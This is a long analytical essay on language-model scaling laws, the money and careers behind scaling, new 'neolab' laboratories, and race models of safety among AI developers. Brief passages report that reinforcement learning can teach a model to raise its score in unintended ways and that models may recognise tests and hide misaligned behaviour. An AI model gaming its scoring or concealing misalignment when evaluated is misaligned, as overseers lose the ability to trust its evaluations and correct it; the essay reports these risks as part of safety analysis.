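The exponents also show how much more compute each improvement takes. Halving the loss from limited model size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the loss from limited data takes about twelve times as many tokens. Doing both takes about 90 times the compute, and the next halving takes 90 times as much again. Forethought argues that better algorithms don't change this pattern. They may let every step use a third of the compute, but each step still takes the same multiple of the one before.

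The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found that the original team's software had stopped too early because the team had averaged a quantity it should have summed. The refit puts E at about 1.82, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. With those constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, a gap about half as large as under the original constants. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), the refit strengthened the usual rule of thumb drawn from the original paper, about 20 training tokens for each parameter.

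### Two years of the wrong advice

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a very different split in 2020. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.73, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. Chang calculates in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this means increasing both model size and data about 3.1 times for the same increase in compute. The gap widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 advice leads to a model about 170 times larger trained on six times the data, while the 2022 advice leads to increasing both roughly 32 times.

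Researchers followed the earlier advice to increase model size faster than training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Gopher had more parameters but trained on no more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large language models of the day had been trained on too little data for their size.

People still disagree about what went wrong. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (June 2026), Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI and co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, treats the 2020 law as a reasonable approximation for small models that people extrapolated too far. Kaplan's models had between 77 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and a slight error in the slope at that scale leads to a large error in predictions for much larger models. His team's parameter count also left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens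 into numbers and make up a large share of a small network. Weng draws on *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), which found that this way of counting, combined with the small scale, explains much of the difference between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on training methods at OpenAI when the law came out, replied within days in a post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. He thinks a bug made the law wrong. 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* reports his argument, but its headline about a trillion in wasted compute goes well beyond what he argues. The more sober *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* notes that Almeida admits he also missed the bug and asks only for a corrective note on the paper.

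The alleged bug concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step can change the parameters. Researchers usually lower it along a planned curve until it is close to zero at the last step, because small final adjustments bring the loss down. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* (2024) explains that the curve therefore has to match the length of the run. Kaplan's team used the same curve for every model, over about 130 billion tokens. Early in such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than a short run with its own curve would reach. On a small budget, this makes a smaller model trained for longer look like the best choice. The distortion fades as the budget grows, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it really does. The loss can also mislead at the end of the run, when the learning rate is so low that the loss levels off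 and the model can look as if it has nothing more to learn.

Hoffmann and colleagues had already criticised the fixed learning-rate curve in 2022, and lecture slides from the University of Maryland, *scaling laws*, call the 2020 laws flawed because of it. Almeida goes further and claims that it was the main cause of the gap. That is hard to reconcile with Pearce and Song, who close much of the gap without changing the learning rate. Both faults probably contributed, since both push the exponent in the same direction.

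### Why nobody noticed sooner

The advice to favour larger models was bad, but it seemed to be confirmed each time a new giant model beat the last one. The formula predicted this improvement, because loss falls whenever the number of parameters, N, rises. An even better model was possible, but nobody had trained it. The shortfall would show up only if somebody paid to train enough models at enough sizes to compare them, and few organisations could afford that.

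The 2020 paper also gave readers a reason not to check the learning-rate curve. Kaplan's team reported that their results were largely independent of it, which was true for the fixed number of tokens they used but not for the unlimited data that the law was meant to cover. Almeida recalls that the curve looked too carefully chosen to suspect. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, shows that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

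*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contained one visible clue to a problem, acknowledging that its curves for compute and for data contradicted each other if extended far enough. A commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* remembers that enthusiasts discussed this contradiction at length online, and that the Chinchilla results appeared to resolve it.

The field corrected itself fairly well here. A rival laboratory found a serious error in two years, the field accepted the correction, and outsiders later corrected that work in turn. But companies had a strong reason to find this error, because it was wasting their compute. The episode is much weaker evidence that the field would be as quick to find an error that harmed other people instead.

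### A new recipe for the same direction

Chinchilla strengthened the faith in scale, even though it beat Gopher at a quarter of the size. It used as much compute as Gopher and performed better, so the correction raised the return on the next investment. It also left intact the claim that mattered most to funders, that loss falls predictably as compute grows. In Lakatos's terms, the corrected exponent belonged to the programme's protective belt of revisable assumptions. The programme was also progressive by his test, because Hoffmann and colleagues predicted, before training the smaller model, that it would win.

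Later repairs to the formula have followed the same pattern. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. As fresh text became scarce, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added a term for repeated data in 2023 and found that the value of each repetition decays exponentially. In 2026 Justin Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely, and found that repetition harms larger models more. Companies now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, and they have moved some of their compute from training to answering queries. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that the industry has stayed committed to scaling but has kept changing what it scales.

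Laboratories kept scaling partly because they measured the returns and found them acceptable. If the fitted exponents had been close to zero, or the irreducible loss E only just below the loss of existing models, the same formula would have been a strong argument for stopping.

### Was it the method or the chips?

Whether those returns show that scaling is the best approach depends on why scaling succeeded. Two short essays give opposing answers. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued that general methods that make use of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. In his view, researchers prefer to build in what they know, which helps for a while but then limits progress. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives an example from the 1970s, when researchers asked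 doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of rules. The resulting program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s but lacked suitable machines. Graphics chips (GPUs) later made deep learning practical. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Approaches whose calculations did not suit GPUs could not benefit from this supply.

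Sutton's history is hard to dismiss, because the pattern recurs in chess, Go, speech and vision, on different generations of hardware. His explanation is weaker, because he credits the falling price of computation, while most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Varoquaux and colleagues cite an estimate that cutting the error on ImageNet to 5% would take another 567 times the compute. If a method wins because people keep raising its budget, its success doesn't show that it would beat other methods given the same budget.

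Hooker's account has a different problem, which is that it is nearly impossible to test. Somebody would have to give a rival approach its own chips and a comparable budget, and nobody has. The finding that design hardly affects the slope of the curve seems to favour Sutton, but all the designs in that comparison were neural networks. Hooker has since attacked scaling more directly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* lists some of her examples, such as Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. This shows that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. It is weaker evidence against scaling as a whole, because Llama-3 8B trained on about four times as much data. It also has no bearing on the hardware lottery, because both models are the same kind of network running on the same kind of chip.

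Altman said at Stanford in 2026 that betting against the scaling of language models now seemed "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Past results support his view of what more compute will do for language models, but they are little evidence about approaches that have never had the compute. Scaling laws also put those approaches at a further disadvantage, because nobody can draw a curve for a new method until somebody has paid to train a whole series of models. Until then, a funder has a forecast for language models and can only hope that the new method will scale. Neural networks would therefore be the safer investment now even if they first won by luck.

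### Average error and particular abilities

The loss that a scaling law predicts is an average over every token in the test text, so it can hide a rare but dangerous capability, just as a benchmark score can. Suppose one token in a million concerns how to make a certain poison, and a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 1. The overall loss would fall by only 0.000001, which is too little to see on the curve. The gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was more than 50,000 times that.

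Harmless abilities are also hard to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined 46 tasks and found that performance scaled predictably on only 39% of them. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* questions that figure, because someone has to judge whether each graph is predictable, and reasonable people may disagree. Hardly anyone denies that prediction sometimes fails, but it is uncertain how often. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* adds that even when a trend extrapolates well, it is unclear how the lower loss will change the model's behaviour.

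The best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI measures loss on its own test data, so these figures are not comparable with those for Gopher. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 made dramatic advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI would be uncontrollable, was harsher in a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

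OpenAI expects more new abilities as its models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.7. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the company does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki says that the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and that smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it.

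Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability, because the training that follows pretraining hardly affects it. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared losses with an in-house index of capability. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
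| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but ranked third in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on loss levels they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doubts that it would work as a limit by itself. Developers could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to raise its score in ways that nobody intended and that would not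 show up in the loss.

Risk might also change predictably with model size. Anthropic gives its models an automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. IT之家 reports that the score falls with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. If that trend were reliable, it would be an argument for larger models, but it rests on four models from one company. Kaplan himself also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a lower score may partly reflect a model that is better at hiding misaligned behaviour.

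Investors can tolerate not knowing which abilities a new model will have, because they profit from the useful ones and ignore the rest. So far, a lower loss has brought enough of the useful ones to pay for the next attempt. The same uncertainty is far more serious for safety, because the harm from a single misused ability can outweigh the benefits of all the others. A laboratory can estimate the cost and loss of its next model, but it has no comparable estimate of the harm the model might do. Anyone who wants to delay the model has to argue from possible harms against a forecast with a good record.

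## How money, compute and careers sustain the direction

A good forecast makes a larger model easier to finance, but the chips still have to be bought, and most of the money comes from a few very large companies. This funding tends to sustain itself. Large models attract investors and customers, whose money buys compute. The compute produces results that other researchers then have to match, and those results attract more money.

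### The size of the bill

The biggest spenders are Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an October 2026 opinion column in The Korea Times, put their capital spending for the year at roughly $760 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own forecasts at the end of that month and got a slightly lower total.

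| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The higher figure probably predates Microsoft's latest cut to its spending guidance. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* gives the earlier guidance as about $190 billion, with which the tops of the four companies' ranges add up to exactly $760 billion. Either total is about three times what the four companies spent two years ago. Most of the money goes to AI, but some of the AI spending is for answering customers' queries, so the totals overstate what the companies spend on developing new models.

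Capital spending has begun to exceed the cash that most of the companies generate. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Outside money therefore matters more than it did, and some investors are uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on one day in October, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, although slow growth in its search business also alarmed investors. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Customers have so far shown less doubt than shareholders. In PYMNTS's own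 summer survey, none of 180 technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter.

Long contracts make a change of direction expensive. The four companies and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on future leases and purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of that is for things other than compute, such as content licences and consumer devices. Meta will be paying for some of its data centres for up to 30 years. Other methods could run in the same buildings, but a company with that much compute on order has little reason to look for methods that need less.

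Cloud companies that invest in AI startups can also get much of their money back as payment for compute. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a report that three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023, and an estimate that these startups pay as much as 80–90% of their early funding to cloud providers. The startups get real compute and may build something valuable with it. But these investors earn less from a startup that needs few chips, even if its research is just as good.

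### Who can still take part

Companies made 93 of the 102 notable AI models released in 2025 and universities made 2, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The rest were joint projects or came from other kinds of organisation. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, partly for record performance. Since compute helps to set records, the count partly measures spending.

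The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to that of 17.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that costs up to $40,000, so $4 million would buy a university about a hundred. Varoquaux and colleagues quote research showing that academic-only teams became rarer in compute-intensive topics as this gap in compute opened. The timing doesn't prove that a lack of compute was the cause, but it is hard to see how a university could take part in such work without enough of it.

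Reviewers can unintentionally put teams with less computing power at a disadvantage. One reviewer wondered whether the problem a paper addressed "would vanish as the data and model become larger", and asked for a demonstration. That is a fair scientific question, but many university teams cannot afford to answer it. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that by rewarding record scores so heavily, the field has made publication depend on access to computing resources.

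Careers have followed the money, but not consistently. According to the 2024 edition of the Stanford index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. But Stanford HAI now reports that the number of new AI PhDs there rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the extra graduates took jobs in academia. Industry's share must therefore have fallen. This weakens the idea that companies are emptying universities of researchers, but academics still need compute and good benchmark scores. The figures also stop before the investment boom of the past two years. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, from January 2026, describes new companies drawing promising students out of academia. One founder, Ben Spector, left his Stanford doctorate at 25 to start a laboratory.

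### The case against "bigger is better"

Varoquaux and colleagues think the concentration on scale rests on two mistaken beliefs: that scale is what drives improvement and that every interesting problem needs it. They plotted performance against model size, memory use or training time on six benchmarks, and fitted a curve to the 75th percentile of the scores to approximate the best available model at each size. The curves tended to level off, but at very different sizes for different tasks. A 0.7-gigabyte model did well at finding objects in photographs, while a broad test of language understanding required more than 20 gigabytes. On data tables like those businesses keep, decision trees beat neural networks and trained much faster. In one well-known study of electronic health records, the appendices show that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted as well as deep learning.

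These results are good evidence against the second belief but weaker evidence against the first. The models on each curve came from different teams with different designs and training methods, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of size. Scores capped at 100% also have to level off eventually. And most of the plots show model size, not the data and compute used in training.

Later results partly support the critics. Stanford HAI describes GPN-Star, a genetics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one nearly 200 times larger. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a language model that relies on carefully selected data, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters, although an OLMo 3 model scored only 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 93% for Grok 4. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, unlike the rapid doubling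 that Varoquaux and colleagues measured up to 2024. However, the largest laboratories have stopped publishing their parameter counts, and estimates of training compute have kept rising.

General-purpose models have meanwhile improved far more than levelling curves would suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Better training methods may explain most of these results, and they explain at least some. But only organisations with a great deal of compute have produced them, and investors will probably see that as a reason to fund more compute.

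### Kitcher's division of labour

Even if the critics are right that the field neglects other methods, individual researchers aren't necessarily making a mistake. The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), which models a community of scientists choosing between two methods for solving a problem. Each additional person working on a method makes it more likely to succeed, but by less than the previous person did.

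An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when ten teams choose between methods A and B. If n teams work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × n/(n + 1) for A and 0.4 × n/(n + 1) for B, and the two outcomes are independent.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
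| 9 | 1 | 54.0% | 20.0% | 63.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 51.4% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Method A is more likely to succeed than method B with the same number of teams. If all ten teams therefore choose A, the community has a 54.5% chance of solving the problem. With six teams on A and four on B, the chance is 67%, because the last four teams add only three percentage points on A and would add far more on B.

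Kitcher found that the wish for credit, a rather selfish motive, can produce the better split. Suppose the teams on a successful method have equal chances of getting the credit for it. When all ten teams are on A, each has a 5.5% chance of credit. A team that moves to B has a 20% chance because no other team is there to share the credit. Others follow until six teams are on A, each with an 8.6% chance, and four are on B, each with an 8% chance. No team can then gain by moving. With other numbers the result may miss the best split, but the wish for credit still draws people away from a crowded method.

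If B could never have more than a 2% chance of success, however many teams worked on it, the community would do best with every team on A. Someone as confident in scaling as Sam Altman could therefore accept the model and see nothing wrong with the current state of the field. The model also leaves out safety. A team would move to B because B might succeed, even if B were more dangerous than A.

### Why machine learning may not split

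Kitcher's mechanism works only if the first team to leave has a fair chance of success on its own. In machine learning, a new method may show little promise until someone tries it with a lot of compute. Suppose B has no chance with fewer than three teams' resources. The first team to move would then lower its chance of credit from 5.5% to zero, so all ten stay on A. If several teams could move together, the ten would still settle at six and four, but someone would have to organise and pay for the move.

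Benchmarks also discourage teams from switching methods, because they reward small improvements to the leading one. If each team on A in the example is guaranteed a reward worth 15% of the prize, staying on A is worth about 20.5% of the prize, compared with 20% for moving to B. Again no team moves, even though the reward for routine progress is fairly small and B has no competitors.

Pay can have the same effect. In Kitcher's model, researchers gain less from a crowded method because more people share the credit. But salaries need not fall as a method gets crowded if rival companies are competing for the same skills. Heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire individual AI experts, according to an article reproduced by Low (2026). An employee keeps the money even if the company's method never reaches general intelligence.

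The example shows that these obstacles could stop a split, but not that they have. Nobody has measured how the chance of a breakthrough depends on how many people pursue it. Researchers also disagree about the odds, so their choices would vary somewhat even if none of them wanted credit. A better test is whether people with good positions in the leading laboratories ever give them up to try something else.

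### The new laboratories

Well-known researchers have left large companies to found "neolabs", which put long-term research ahead of early profit. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Other counts differ widely because the term has no agreed definition. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* counts more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) cites the investment firm Leonis Capital's total of 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion since 2024, which includes robotics and AI for science.

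This is the best evidence that something like Kitcher's mechanism still works. Investors can fund an alternative to language models without believing that language models are a dead end. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several of these laboratories, expects most of them to fall short of the frontier but says that one success could justify a whole portfolio. Benchmark-driven academic careers reward small improvements, but such improvements are worth little to these laboratories. As the investor Ashu Garg says in the article that Low reproduces, "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter".

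However, researchers who leave a large company may still work on scaling. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, compares six of the best-known new laboratories. The last column gives FutureSearch's median estimate of each laboratory's compute at the end of 2028, measured by electrical power draw. The estimates have very wide error ranges.

| Laboratory and founder | Money raised | Approach | Forecast compute |
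|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | about $8 billion | Mostly undisclosed | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati) | over $2 billion | Language models and tools for adapting them | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | about $4.6 billion | Language models that anyone can download | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | Learning from experience instead of human data | 0.16 gigawatts |
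| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | first round still open | Automated research, probably using other companies' models | 0.21 gigawatts |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | about $1 billion | World models | 0.028 gigawatts |

Only Ineffable and AMI have clearly rejected language models as the route to general intelligence. Together they have raised about $2.1 billion, an eighth of the roughly $17 billion raised by all six. Ineffable has changed what its model learns from, but it still needs a great deal of compute, and has arranged to use one of the largest clusters of new Nvidia chips on Google's cloud. AMI, with 6% of the money, is the only one of the six that may depend much less on scale, though its small scale so far may only mean that its research is at an early stage.

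The six are not a random sample, and the laboratory that departs most clearly from scaling, Spector's company Flapping Airplanes, is not among them. It is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and compute. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, another $1 billion later in the year. Investors will evidently fund a serious attempt to avoid scaling. If it succeeds, though, the largest companies could use the savings to scale up further, as AlexNet's successors did.

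Sutskever's laboratory shows how hard it is to avoid depending on compute. He helped start the era of scaling, and he said in late 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research". Yet in July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in his company and gave it priority access to its next generation of chips. The companies say the deal will increase the laboratory's compute about tenfold. Nvidia is also the most active strategic investor in neolabs. Radical Ventures reports that compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, and that guaranteed access to it for several years is now harder to get than capital.

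The large companies can also hire people back. Thinking Machines lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January. Most founders who stay independent made their names in the leading laboratories, and more than 40 came from DeepMind. Sina Tech contrasts neolabs with biotechnology companies, whose value investors can revise at each stage of clinical trials. A neolab has few such tests, so its value depends largely on who works there and which other investors want to join. Researchers who have succeeded at scaling are therefore among the best placed to raise money for other approaches.

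The sums are also small compared with the spending they would have to redirect. The four largest companies spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, so the $23 billion that *The Economist* counted equals about ten days of their spending. Even Leonis Capital's much broader total is less than half of what they spent that quarter. A promising idea can start on a small budget, as AlexNet did, but if it needs to grow before it can compete, its backers will probably have to buy compute from the same companies.

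Few of the new laboratories changed their methods in response to a safety critique. Conjecture, which works on alignment, has studied an approach called Cognitive Emulation that would limit what a system can do and make its reasoning easier for people to follow. Safe Superintelligence, which has far more funding, intends to increase its models' capabilities as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead.

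## How competition between laboratories works against restraint

Some people who build frontier models believe that such models could cause a catastrophe. They continue partly because they expect rival laboratories to continue regardless. Economists and philosophers have modelled this situation as a race in which every team would like to be careful, but a team that is much more careful than the others risks losing.

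### A race between two equal teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for all the teams.

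Suppose two teams are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. A team that drops to 0.79 wins for certain and expects 0.79. Its rival then expects 0.395, and can nearly double that by dropping to 0.78.

| Safety of team A | Safety of team B | A expects | B expects |
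|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.395 |
| 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both teams have the same safety level s, each has an expected payoff of 0.75s. A team that goes slightly lower wins outright and expects almost s, so each team gains by undercutting the other at every level above zero. The undercutting stops only when neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. At that point, a team that became careful alone would not prevent the disaster, because it would lose the race and its rival would cause it. Both teams would have done better to stay at 0.8, but neither could make the other stay there.

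### What a lead or a friendlier rival changes

A team with a clear lead can take some precautions without being overtaken. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff slightly below 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would also be just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

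The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Hostility, which is 0.5 in this example, is how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own.

| Size of the lead | Winner's safety, hostility 0.5 | Winner's safety, hostility 0.25 | Winner's safety, hostility 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
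| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When teams are less hostile, a given lead allows the leading team to keep more safety, but teams that are exactly level still have a reason to undercut each other on safety. Even at a hostility of 0.1, two equal teams with a safety level of 0.8 each have an expected payoff of 0.76, while a team that undercuts the other has one of 0.79. The incentive disappears only if the teams do not care at all who wins.

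Real teams may not know how they compare, and Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is less likely when they don't. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and hostility between teams is 0.5, their formulas give two teams a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% when both teams know both capabilities, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions. Adding a third team raises these chances to 67% and 75%, respectively.

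### How far the model applies

The model has one winner, while several companies now sell AI systems of similar quality. It leaves out law, so nobody can fine or stop a careless team, and reputation, so customers never avoid one. Teams choose once and cannot respond to each other over time. Precautions in the model always slow teams down, although some real safety techniques also improve the product. The first three simplifications make the race look more dangerous than a real one would be, and the last two probably do too.

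Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relaxes the assumption that being early guarantees a laboratory the main commercial prize. Being early only improves its odds, and a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. The laboratories also share the danger, so each of the three counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, while it keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. Gan applies this to the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists.

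| Situation | Share of compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 81% |
| Three laboratories, one slows down alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Three laboratories obey a common limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The order of the rows is more informative than the figures, which are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the other inputs so that three racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common limit reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller drop in percentage points.

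People may not behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

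Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers also found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks too, though this result was weaker. Both findings fit the race model, but they came from exploratory analysis. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and a shared disaster might make people either more or less careful.

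### Laboratories founded out of worry

Several leading laboratories exist because their founders worried about the others. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit the following year, partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which began work in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, though ambition and money no doubt played a part each time.

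In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medicine, and that by 2016 he was working on its risks and wondering whether to stay. He concluded that the chance of disaster depended on how developers trained, tested and released their models, and that a company that did these things well, and led others to copy it, could make AI safer than if the company did not exist. Nobody can check that claim directly, because it compares the present with a history in which Anthropic was never founded. The case for it rests on four arguments, which other laboratories also use in various forms.

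### "Others will build it anyway"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" and deprives people of the benefits. The same reasoning applies to rival companies. If one laboratory stops, its customers and many of its researchers can go to another.

Every careful founder who accepts the argument that others would build the technology anyway adds another competitor. In both the Oxford model and Gan's, the danger rises with the number of teams. A new laboratory also strengthens the argument for everyone else. OpenAI, for example, can now point to Anthropic as one of those others.

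Defenders can reply that both models treat all the teams as alike, whereas a more careful newcomer might win or change how the rest behave. But unless it has a good lead, a team that badly wants to beat its rivals will cut its precautions when they do, however cautious it was at the start.

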